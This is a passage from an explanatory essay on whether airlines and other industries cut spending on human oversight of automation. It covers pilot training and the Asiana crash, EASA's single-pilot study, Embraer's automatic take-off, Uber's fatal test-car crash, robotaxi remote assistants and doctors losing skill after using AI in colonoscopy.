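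The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off the automatic speed control, failing to watch the airspeed and abandoning the landing too late. It also listed contributing factors, including fatigue and the complexity of the 777's automatic systems, which neither Boeing's documents nor Asiana's training explained well enough. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014), the board found that the captain lacked the training to fly the jet manually and that the instructor, who had 3,200 hours on the 777, had not supervised him properly.

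Asiana's policy emphasised full use of the automation and did not encourage manual flying on ordinary flights. The NTSB thought that if the captain had flown the 777 by hand more during training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. One of the investigation's 27 recommendations was that Asiana provide more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights.

It is hard to judge how much the policy was to blame. The captain had spent too little time on the 777 for a ban on practice to have eroded his skill on that aircraft, although he had previously been an Airbus captain at the same airline. The crew also wrongly believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, a mistake that more hand-flying might not have prevented. According to Airport Technology, the board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had relied too much on automated systems without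 fully understanding how those systems interacted.

A pilot who has switched off all the automation knows that controlling the speed is entirely up to them, but one who leaves the autothrottle on shares that responsibility with a system that may stop controlling it. Yet some airlines let pilots switch off only the autopilot. Among pilots in the Middle East and North Africa, 725 told IATA that their airline let them switch off the autopilot, but only 99 ticked the option of switching off the autothrottle as well. In Europe, the corresponding figures were 450 and 501. A policy that allows some manual flying may therefore give pilots no practice at controlling speed.

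The NTSB did not attribute Asiana's policy to cost-cutting. The crash supports the view that pilots can lose practice, or never get enough, because of a rule that may have saved the airline very little.

### Evidence about training budgets

Cost-cutting is more likely to affect simulator time, because an airline could save a substantial amount there. But airlines seldom publish what they spend on pilot training, let alone why they don't spend more, so most of the direct evidence is testimony.

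In a 2021 paper reported by AirlineRatings, senior pilots in the flight operations group of Britain's Royal Aeronautical Society wrote that managers at some airlines appear to take the industry's low accident rate as proof of low risk. According to the paper, those managers then regard any training beyond the legal minimum and the manufacturer's recommendations as an unnecessary expense. The group also said that many airlines had cut full-flight simulator time to the legal minimum. AirlineRatings gives no figures for these cuts and does not name the airlines.

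Captain Robert Scott, a member of the group, offered a slightly different explanation. He said many chief executives and training managers had been seduced by the idea that modern aircraft are so reliable that pilots need few traditional skills. If he is right, these managers cut training because they trusted the automation, and the saving was a welcome result. Telling this motive apart from thrift would require a record of their discussions, and the two can easily reinforce each other.

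A former Airbus training captain told AirlineRatings that leading airlines such as Cathay Pacific and Singapore Airlines often doubled the required training hours, while others would not even pay for basic Airbus training because it was too expensive. This is one unnamed person's recollection, but it is unusually specific about the motive. It also suggests that an airline can train its pilots generously and still tightly restrict hand-flying, because both airlines are based in Asia, where most of the pilots who responded to IATA reported limits on manual flying.

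Accounts of the trend conflict. Haslbeck and colleagues write that the compulsory hours of manual training are to fall with each new aircraft type, to make type-rating courses less demanding, but they cite no source. ICAO's panel remarked that new automation did not necessarily reduce training. Neither gives figures for training hours over time, which would settle the matter. The panel's remark could also hold even if pilots did less manual flying in training, because a course can stay the same length while more of it is spent on operating computers.

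Something similar seems to happen in recurrent training. About 60% of the pilots who answered IATA's question said that less than a fifth of this training went to manual flying, and many put it at around 30 minutes a session. Some explained that compulsory items filled the time, and one wrote that there were "too many items to be covered so manual flying takes a back seat". When a regulator adds an exercise and the airline keeps the session at four hours, another exercise has to be shortened or dropped, even though nobody has cut the budget. Airlines could pay for longer sessions, and their unwillingness to do so may be the most common way they economise on the human backup.

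Southwest's contract with Boeing is stronger evidence, because it set the compensation Boeing would owe if Southwest's pilots needed more training. The airline clearly cared about that cost. This does not show that Southwest wanted its pilots to be less capable. It accepted a course that the FAA had approved, and it did not know what Boeing had left out of the manual.

Airlines' requests for exemptions are another possible source of evidence. In 2022 Republic Airways, a US regional airline, asked the FAA to let graduates of its own training programme become first officers with 750 flight hours instead of 1,500. The airline had a commercial interest in a larger supply of pilots, but it also argued that its structured programme would produce better ones. The FAA refused. The request is a poor example of an airline trying to train less, because trainees mostly pay for those hours themselves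 and Republic was offering more formal training in exchange for fewer hours. Airlines also asked to postpone recurrent training during the pandemic, and regulators let them, but closed simulator centres and travel bans are enough to explain those requests.

Some airlines clearly do more than the rules require. Pilots at the large European airline studied by Haslbeck and colleagues had four simulator events a year, although European rules require only two checks. At least one airline wanted a simulator session for the MAX until Boeing talked it out of the idea. The Royal Aeronautical Society group named Qantas, Cathay Pacific and British Airways as airlines with excellent safety records, and said that some airlines set standards far above the legal minimum. All of these airlines face much the same financial incentive, so what each one does must also depend considerably on its management.

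### The record after US deregulation

If financial pressure makes airlines less safe, the effect should have appeared after 1978, when the United States deregulated its airlines. Until then, a federal board controlled fares and routes, which protected airlines from much competition. Afterwards, airlines had to compete on price, and several went bankrupt. The FAA's safety rules stayed in force.

The accident rate kept falling. This is good evidence against the strongest fears of the time, but it does not show that competition was harmless, because flying was becoming safer almost everywhere. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that passengers' risk of death worldwide more than halved between 1968–1977 and 1978–1987, when most other countries still regulated fares and routes. In the 1970s the FAA had also required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the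 ground. An improvement that large could hide a modest loss of safety from reduced training.

Average figures also don't show the change in which airlines served small cities. Large airlines withdrew their jets from many of these cities, and commuter airlines with propeller aircraft replaced them. The commuter airlines had worse safety records at first, although they improved during the 1980s. A passenger from a small town might therefore have faced a greater risk on one leg of a trip even while each type of airline was becoming safer.

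Deregulation provides even less evidence about training, because the FAA kept its minimum standards throughout. At most, we can conclude that airlines under new financial pressure did not reduce safety enough to reverse a strong downward trend in accidents.

### Profits and accidents

Economists have also studied whether financially weaker airlines are less safe. Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She found that less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and incidents, and that the link was stronger among the smaller airlines. Gregory Noronha and Vijay Singal (2004) used credit ratings instead of profits and also found that financially stronger airlines were safer. An earlier study by Devra Golbe (1986) found no clear link.

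Georges Dionne and colleagues (1997) studied debt at Canadian airlines. Finances should affect safety most at the weakest airlines, because the owners of an airline close to failure have the least to lose in a crash. A study of healthy airlines could therefore easily miss the effect.

Peter Madsen (2013), in *Perils and Profits*, suggested another reason for the conflicting results. He compared US airlines' profits with their targets and found that accidents and incidents were most likely at airlines close to their target. Managers at these airlines may be the most tempted to take risks, because a small saving can decide whether they meet the target. The same saving is unnecessary for an airline far above its target and too small to help one far below. If Madsen is right, accidents do not rise steadily as profits fall, so studies that look for that pattern can produce conflicting results.

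None of this evidence isolates the effect of training. An airline that is short of money can also keep old aircraft for longer, spend less on maintenance, hire less experienced pilots, roster tired ones, or do several of these at once. Poor management could also cause both low profits and accidents, without either causing the other. Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013) tried to explain how finances affect accidents by including safety investment in their analysis. But safety investment is a broad category, so a link between it and accidents would not show how much an extra simulator session contributes.

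Fatal accidents have also become too rare to reveal modest differences in safety between airlines. Suppose that poorer airlines had 20% more fatal accidents per flight than richer ones, and that both groups made the same number of flights. Researchers would need about 220 accidents in the richer group and 264 in the poorer one before the gap was twice as large as the typical random variation. At the 2024 rate of ten fatal accidents a year, it would take about 48 years to reach that total of 484. Inadequate training could therefore raise the fatal accident rate by 20% without researchers being able to prove it from fatal accidents alone.

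Researchers can count less serious incidents instead, but many of these are known only if someone reports them, so an airline that punishes pilots for deviations may look safer than one that encourages pilots to report them. Tail strikes, in which the rear of the aircraft scrapes the runway, are harder to hide. Mohan Ranganathan, a former Boeing instructor, said in The New Indian Express's *Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills* (2026) that repeated tail strikes at an airline clearly raise questions about its training.

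Flight recorders offer a more direct measure. In data from one airline outside Europe, Advani's team found that 25% to 30% of pilots began using a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, according to Halldale. Most of those landings would not have counted as bad, so accident and incident statistics would have missed the problem. An airline that added or removed a simulator day could compare its pilots' recorded approaches before and after the change to see whether their flying had improved or worsened.

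## Plans to fly with fewer pilots

Crew size is the clearest test of whether the industry wants automation in order to save on labor costs. A company that wants to remove a pilot from the cockpit must persuade a regulator, while an airline seldom has to explain its training budget to outsiders.

EASA commissioned a group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, to study two kinds of reduced-crew operation. In an extended minimum crew operation, two pilots work together for take-off, climb, descent and landing, but during the cruise one flies alone while the other rests. In a single-pilot operation, there is only one pilot on board.

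### The flight engineer

Cockpit crews have shrunk before, and flying kept getting safer. Until the early 1980s, most large airliners carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots and managed the engines, fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure. Computers then became able to monitor these systems and alert the pilots only when something needed attention. McDonnell Douglas, Boeing and Airbus designed new jets for two pilots, and airlines liked paying one fewer salary on every flight.

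The main US pilots' union argued that two people would be overloaded in crowded airspace or an emergency, and it threatened a nationwide stoppage. It also had jobs to protect, and new pilots at many US airlines started as flight engineers. In 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force under John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, to settle the dispute. The task force concluded that July that two pilots could fly the new jets safely and that safety did not justify a third crew member. The union accepted the result. Boeing had been building its first 767s with an engineer's station, and it converted them to two-pilot cockpits.

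The later record shows no sign that the task force was wrong. The closest comparison is between versions of the Boeing 747. The 747-400 of 1989 eliminated the flight engineer, and its accident rate has been much lower than that of earlier versions. But it also had better engines and instruments, and airlines flew it in a safer era. The industry removed a crew member partly to save money and still became safer, but the record does not show what a third person would have added to a modern cockpit.

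Individual accidents provide evidence both for and against the value of a larger crew. In 1972 an Eastern Air Lines crew of three became absorbed in a faulty indicator light, and their jet descended into the Everglades because nobody was watching the altitude. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled the flight controls. The three crew members steered with the other two engines, helped by a training captain who happened to be a passenger and worked the throttles. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

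### From two pilots to one

The removal of the flight engineer is a weak precedent for removing the second pilot. The engineer mostly managed machinery, and automation could take over most of that work. The cockpit still had two pilots, who could catch each other's mistakes and take control if the other collapsed.

Aviation doctors have put a number on what the second pilot contributes. Under their "1% rule", a pilot may fly as one of two if the chance of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1% a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. The reasoning, which Mitchell and Evans reviewed in 2004, then makes two allowances. Only about a tenth of a short flight is so close to the ground that a collapse is immediately dangerous, and the other pilot is expected to fail to recover the aircraft in about one such case in 100. The risk of a crash per flight hour is then:

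1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

One in a billion is also the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Without a second pilot or a system that can land the aircraft, a pilot's incapacitation is fatal at any point in the flight, so the risk goes back up to one in a million, 1,000 times the limit.

US records from the 1980s fit this reasoning. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), part of the NLR study on single-pilot flying, cites 32 incapacitations on charter and similar flights, which led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airline flights had 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. The charter pilots did not have the emergency systems that can now land some small aircraft automatically, so a modern single-pilot aircraft should do better.

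Total collapse is also rarer than subtle incapacitation, which pilots surveyed for the same study reported noticing in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include tiredness, but even a small fraction of that rate would far exceed one in a million.

Rutten and colleagues conclude that a single-pilot airliner would in practice have to be able to fly itself, including choosing an airport and landing there. The pilot would mostly monitor, but would have to make any decisions that nobody had foreseen, perhaps after hours of inactivity and with no colleague to help. Bainbridge's warning about operators who only watch would fully apply to this pilot.

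### What one pilot fewer would save

The largest published estimate of savings comes from the investment bank UBS, which calculated in 2017 that pilotless aircraft could save the industry more than $35bn a year, mostly in pilots' pay and training. UBS included business jets and helicopters as well as airliners, and assumed that regulators and passengers would accept pilotless flight. In its survey, over half the respondents said they would be unlikely to board such an aircraft.

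Single-pilot airliners would save roughly $500m a year for the invented airline in the earlier example, which has 5,000 pilots and makes 750,000 flights a year. This assumes that each pilot costs $200,000 a year and that the airline would need half as many. The saving is about $670 a flight, and 25 times the $20m the airline saved by declining the extra simulator session. The airline would also no longer have to train the pilots it had cut.

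Providing backup for emergencies would use up some of the saving from flying with fewer pilots. One proposal is to carry another employee who can land the aircraft in an emergency, but that employee would need regular practice. Another is to give each flight its own pilot on the ground, which Rutten and colleagues dismiss because it needs as many people as before. Using pilots on the ground would reduce staffing only if each looked after several flights, and one pilot could then face two emergencies at once.

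An extended minimum crew would save money only on long flights. US rules let two pilots fly for at most nine hours, so a ten-hour flight needs a third pilot so that the crew can take turns resting. If two pilots could fly it by resting one at a time, and a return trip took three working days, the airline would save between $1,500 and $9,000 a trip, based on the daily pay estimated earlier. With 600 passengers over the two flights, that is between $2.50 and $15 each. The lower half of the range is more realistic, since the pilot no longer needed would usually be a lower-paid first officer.

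In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, NLR researchers Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) reviewed an airline's costs and found that extended minimum crews would leave most of them unchanged. They assumed that legal limits on pilots' hours would stay as they are, so an airline could not drop the third pilot. But they also describe the aim of the concept as reducing the number of pilots needed on long-haul flights. In *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, written for the same project, Ferraiuolo (2025) likewise expects that two pilots might be able to make longer flights. The business case therefore depends on changing the limits, and the researchers saw no sign that this would happen.

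### The European study

NLR worked with the German aerospace centre DLR and the consultancy Deep Blue, and published the results in June 2025. The researchers listed what a crew has to handle on an ordinary flight, from a radio call to an engine failure, and asked for each what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two sets of simulator trials. The trials in an A320 simulator covered fatigue, boredom and waking up, while those in an A350 simulator covered normal flight and system failures. In the arrangement they tested, one pilot was alone for up to two and a half hours.

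The lone pilots had trouble staying alert. In the A320 trials, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilot who is awake gets more tired, even though the concept is meant to let pilots rest more.

No available device could detect an incapacitated pilot as reliably as a colleague can, but even colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice simulated subtle incapacitation in a 1971 experiment. Cameras can measure how far a pilot's eyelids have closed, but they may not work if the pilot wears sunglasses or the light is poor. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but an incapacitated pilot could go unnoticed between checks, and cargo flights have no flight attendants.

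The second pilot may also be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. European guidance already lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, with 20 minutes to recover before taking control. In the trials, most pilots found it hard to keep to such a waiting period once something had gone wrong, especially if the captain was the one waking up. The worst case is a sudden loss of cabin pressure. At 35,000 feet a person can function for only 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

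A pilot flying alone has no colleague to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake was noticed only after the resting pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision together. Software can make predictable checks, such as whether a number is within range, but the researchers found no substitute for a colleague's judgement.

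A more basic difficulty was toilet breaks. The pilot flying must stay strapped in while the other rests, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average. A pilot who cannot wait would leave the controls to someone who had just woken up.

Some results were more favourable. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. But the pilot who had been resting was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, and few crews took part.

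The most important condition for the human backup may be the manufacturers' own requirement that the lone pilot fly only with the autopilot on. Rutten and colleagues add that the autopilot must remain available after a system failure. When false airspeed readings disconnected the autopilot on Air France 447, two pilots together could not cope. An extended minimum crew would have had only one pilot awake at that moment. Unless the new autopilot can keep working through such a fault, the lone pilot would need better manual skills than either member of a normal crew, but would have no more practice.

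### Not demonstrated, and not disproved

EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, equivalent safety between one-pilot and two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Gilbert quotes this in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, along with the agency's qualification that it holds within the limits of the research. Those who wanted the change had the burden of proof and did not meet it, but this does not prove that flying with one pilot is unsafe.

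Manufacturers gave the researchers no details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. The researchers could say what such a system would have to do, but not whether it would work. A future cockpit might therefore pass even though the present one failed.

No practical trial could directly settle whether flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. The fly-by-wire jets in Airbus's statistics have 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights. By a standard rule of thumb, researchers would need 75 million flights without a fatal accident to be 95% confident that a new way of flying is no worse than that. All the world's fly-by-wire jets together would take more than three years to make that many flights. Showing that one pilot is slightly more dangerous would be about as hard. Regulators therefore have to work through the second pilot's tasks and ask what will do each one instead.

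The study gives real grounds for doubt on that test, because it identified tasks for which nobody has shown a replacement. Supporters can reply that two-pilot crews are less alert than the comparison implies. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reports that nearly 77% of pilots in a union survey had experienced microsleeps in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. If so, some airliners already fly for short periods with one alert pilot or none. But the same figure is a strong argument against leaving one tired pilot alone, since a second pilot can at least notice a problem and speak up.

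### Who stands to gain

Manufacturers asked EASA to consider the idea, and Airbus has been its most visible supporter. In a December 2022 presentation, summarised by Rutten and colleagues, Airbus said its design aims included managing drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload, giving the pilot more help with failures and allowing a safe toilet break, while preserving the pilot's role. These are sensible aims, and several would make two-pilot flying safer too. Airbus would also profit, because an airline would probably pay more for an aircraft that needs fewer pilots, much as Southwest valued one that needed less training.

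How an airline could use fewer pilots depends on the length of its flights. Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific, which flies many long routes, was working with Airbus on using a lone pilot during the A350's cruise, possibly from 2025. Ryanair's flights are too short for a rest period, so it would gain only from having one pilot for the whole flight. Its chief executive, Michael O'Leary, has said he would like to see one pilot flying its 737s, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. His remark is the clearest sign of a wish to save on crew, but he is known for provocation and was expressing an opinion rather than announcing a plan.

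The unions have the opposite interest, because their members' jobs are at stake. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls the concept "commercially driven". The international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) made the same charge to ICAO's assembly in August 2025. Their paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, also claims that the concept would raise airlines' costs, but gives no figures. Both claims could be true, since a company can pursue savings it never achieves. The unions also argue that pilots' skills would suffer, because junior pilots learn much of the job by flying beside senior ones and would learn less if one of the two were asleep.

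EASA gains no pay or sales from the outcome, though it charges manufacturers for certification work. The agency was nervous about the subject, and Ferraiuolo records that it had the project stop promoting its website and stay away from public events. The result still did not suit the manufacturers.

In late 2026, the EU and the United States still require two pilots on large airliners. EASA wants to develop a "smart cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, and to demonstrate its value with two pilots before anyone considers fewer. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is also moving towards requirements for artificial intelligence in cockpits. This sequence protects passengers from an untested crew of one. It also means that automation may take over more of the flying long before airlines can cut crews and save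 on salaries, so pilots could lose practice in the meantime.

### Automatic take-off with two pilots

The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer has already automated part of the take-off without changing the crew. On 30 November 2026 it announced that Brazil's regulator, ANAC, had certified the system for the E195-E2, a regional jet. Embraer says the system is the first of its kind on a commercial aircraft.

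The pilots line the aircraft up, arm the system, advance the thrust levers and keep the jet straight on the runway. At the calculated speed, the software raises the nose, a step called rotation, and then flies the initial climb. According to FlightGlobal's *Embraer underlines safety aspects of automatic rotation and take-off system*, the software first limits how far it raises the nose to keep the tail off the runway, then raises it further as soon as the wheels leave the ground.

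Automating take-off saves airlines money by reducing the runway length a jet needs. Pilots raise the nose a little early or late, and faster or slower than one another, so the required take-off distance includes an allowance for this variation. CHIP, a Polish technology site, explains that regulators can reduce the allowance for software that repeats the manoeuvre almost exactly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jet needs 1,350 metres at a given weight plus 120 metres for variation between pilots, and the runway is 1,470 metres long. If the software needs an allowance of only 30 metres, the airline can use the spare 90 metres to carry more passengers or fuel.

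Embraer estimated in 2024 that the system would add 350 nautical miles to the jet's range from London City, which has a short runway. The Rio Times' *Embraer Wins Approval for Automatic Takeoff* (2026) notes that the company's announcement of the certification gave no figures for range or runway length. The US airline Avelo named the system among its reasons for ordering 50 of the jets, according to AVweb's *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*.

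This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that firms automate to spend less on staff. The aircraft still has two pilots, and the airline earns more because the aircraft can carry more or fly further. But take-off is one of the few times when most pilots still fly by hand, and they lose that practice if their airline routinely uses the automatic take-off system.

### Taking over during rotation

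Embraer designed the system to switch itself off after a single failure and return control to the pilot without a significant deviation. The pilot must then notice that the nose is not rising or has stopped rising, and finish the manoeuvre by hand. Pulling too hard could strike the tail on the runway, but any delay lengthens the takeoff. At 140 knots, a plausible speed for this moment, the jet covers 72 metres every second. In the invented example, a pilot who hesitated for 1.25 seconds would use up the 90 metres that the software had saved.

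The FAA has not yet approved the system, but it has proposed tight limits on the software. AVweb's *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* reports that the system's expected variations may add no more than 1% to the take-off distance with both engines running, and nothing to the published distance after an engine failure. On a take-off of 1,400 metres, 1% is 14 metres, which the aircraft covers in a fifth of a second, faster than any pilot can take over. US rules also add 15% to the measured distance when both engines are running, which should absorb a short delay. They make no such addition after an engine failure, so the hardest case would be losing an engine and the system together, which should be extremely rare unless one fault can cause both.

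AVweb's *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification* reports that officials from ANAC, Brazil's aviation regulator, watched tests in crosswinds and evaluated how the pilots responded. Those pilots knew they were testing the system and had spent their careers rotating by hand. The assumption that pilots can step in will be harder to rely on in 20 years, when a first officer may have rotated by hand mostly in a simulator.

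Before certification, Embraer planned to train pilots for the system in a half-day ground class. Pilots can learn in a class when the software disengages, but they need a simulator to practise taking over halfway through a rotation. On a long runway, crews can also keep practising the rotation itself by leaving the system off, with no loss of payload.

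## Human oversight in cars, hospitals and nuclear plants

Regulators decide how many pilots an airliner carries and how often they must take a test. In some other industries, the company that pays for the human backup also decides how many people to employ and how well to train them. Self-driving cars, medicine and nuclear power differ in what the person must do for the safety argument to hold, how much that person costs and who sets the minimum staffing and training.

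### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

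Uber relied heavily on the operator. If the software calculated that a crash was unavoidable, it would not brake hard to soften the impact, because Uber expected the operator to step in. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

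The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash.

Like the airline pilots whose minds wandered on autopilot, the operator had the skill to take over but was not paying attention. She had completed a three-week course, which covered jaywalking pedestrians, and had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, so poor training does not explain her lapse. The NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor and blamed her distraction, which it called a typical effect of automation complacency. It noted that people get worse at noticing failures as a system becomes more reliable.

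Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. The same staff could now run up to twice as many cars, which halved the labour cost of each one, though Uber did not call the change a saving.

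The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. This is better evidence of cutting spending on the human backup than most of what is known about airlines' training budgets, because the company made a specific cut and explained why. Whether a second person would have prevented the crash is less certain, since that person might have been looking at a laptop, but a colleague's presence would probably have discouraged the operator from watching television at the wheel.

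Uber also neglected a much cheaper safeguard. Cameras already filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Their reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, so managers had reason to check more often. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

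No regulator had set a minimum crew. Arizona required only that someone inside or outside the car direct it if necessary, and the federal government offered voluntary guidance.

### Remote workers for robotaxis

Robotaxis now carry passengers without drivers, and workers in distant offices help with situations the software may not be able to handle alone. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 such workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one worker for about 43 cars, although some cars will be parked or charging. Waymo keeps its actual staffing ratio confidential. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour a worker is on duty.

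These workers cost little per ride. If each costs $30 an hour, a figure assumed here for illustration, keeping 70 on duty around the clock costs about 90 cents for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. With one worker for every three cars, the cost would be almost $13 a ride. China long required roughly that ratio before loosening it, according to Human Progress (2026), a website that promotes optimism about technology and is a weak source on Chinese regulation. A company held to such a ratio would find it much harder to compete with ordinary taxis.

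The safety case for driverless vehicles depends far less on remote staff than an airliner's depends on its pilots. In letters to the US senator Edward Markey, the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026) and six other companies all said that their remote staff normally give advice, such as a path around an obstacle, and that the vehicle decides whether it can follow the advice safely. Tesla's staff can also drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but has used it only in training.

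If nobody answers, the vehicle is supposed to find a safe place and stop. An airliner cannot do this, which is the best reason for accepting a much smaller human backup in a car. Waymo also says its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but the difference would be hard to dismiss even if the true figure were somewhat lower.

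The argument has two weak points. The car may follow bad advice, as happened when a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the NTSB's investigation of that incident as a reason to doubt that cars reliably reject unsafe suggestions. Stopping in the wrong place can also be dangerous. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, warned developers that driverless vehicles had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

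Nobody outside the companies can tell whether 70 workers are enough, because all seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles request help. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a worker answers. That suggests the workers are not essential to most trips, but it doesn't show how long a car waits when it needs a worker.

The companies largely set their own training standards too. Waymo certifies its workers separately for each kind of request and retrains them every six months. Motional's initial training takes about 60 days. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says it uses both local and overseas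 staff because it needs round-the-clock cover, and does not mention wages. Only its US staff handle collisions and other complex events.

No federal standard governs this work, as the senator's office points out. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In July it began collecting comments for new guidance that will cover remote assistance. It also allowed Zoox, another of the seven companies, to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that the agency can adjust the conditions on Zoox as the technology develops, and that Zoox still needs state permits. States can set stricter rules, and Zoox says its training meets a California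 rule for remote staff.

Markey has asked federal officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office has also announced a bill that would set standards for remote workers' qualifications, their location and connection delays. The announced standards do not cover how many vehicles each worker may support.

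### Doctors who use AI in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps, some of which could become cancer. AI software can now mark possible polyps on the screen while the doctor looks. The doctor remains responsible for the examination and has to find polyps unaided when the software is unavailable.

Doctors' skill at finding polyps during a colonoscopy is easier to measure than pilots' skill at handling emergencies. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn cancerous. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

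*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced AI. The study covered only examinations done without AI, by 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), about 39 fewer patients than at the earlier rate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the results.

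The fall is too large to attribute to chance alone (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the two periods were short. Patients may have differed between the periods, or detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences and still found a decline.

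A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors and measure | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, afterwards |
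|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced: adenomas | 28.4% | Not compared here | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced: polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced: polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors were no better or worse at the end of the trial than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

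The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after doctors' exposure to AI were 0.69 times what they had been before, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.89. For experienced doctors in Norway, the corresponding range for larger polyps was 0.76 to 1.12. Both ranges include 0.85, which would be a real decline. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, where doctors might lose the most skill because AI helps most with them. And the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

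Timing may matter more. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone. That would be better news for a hospital that gives up AI than for one whose software suddenly fails. Airline pilots are in the same position as the Polish doctors, because the autopilot disconnects while they are still using it regularly.

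### Whether hospitals save staff or training

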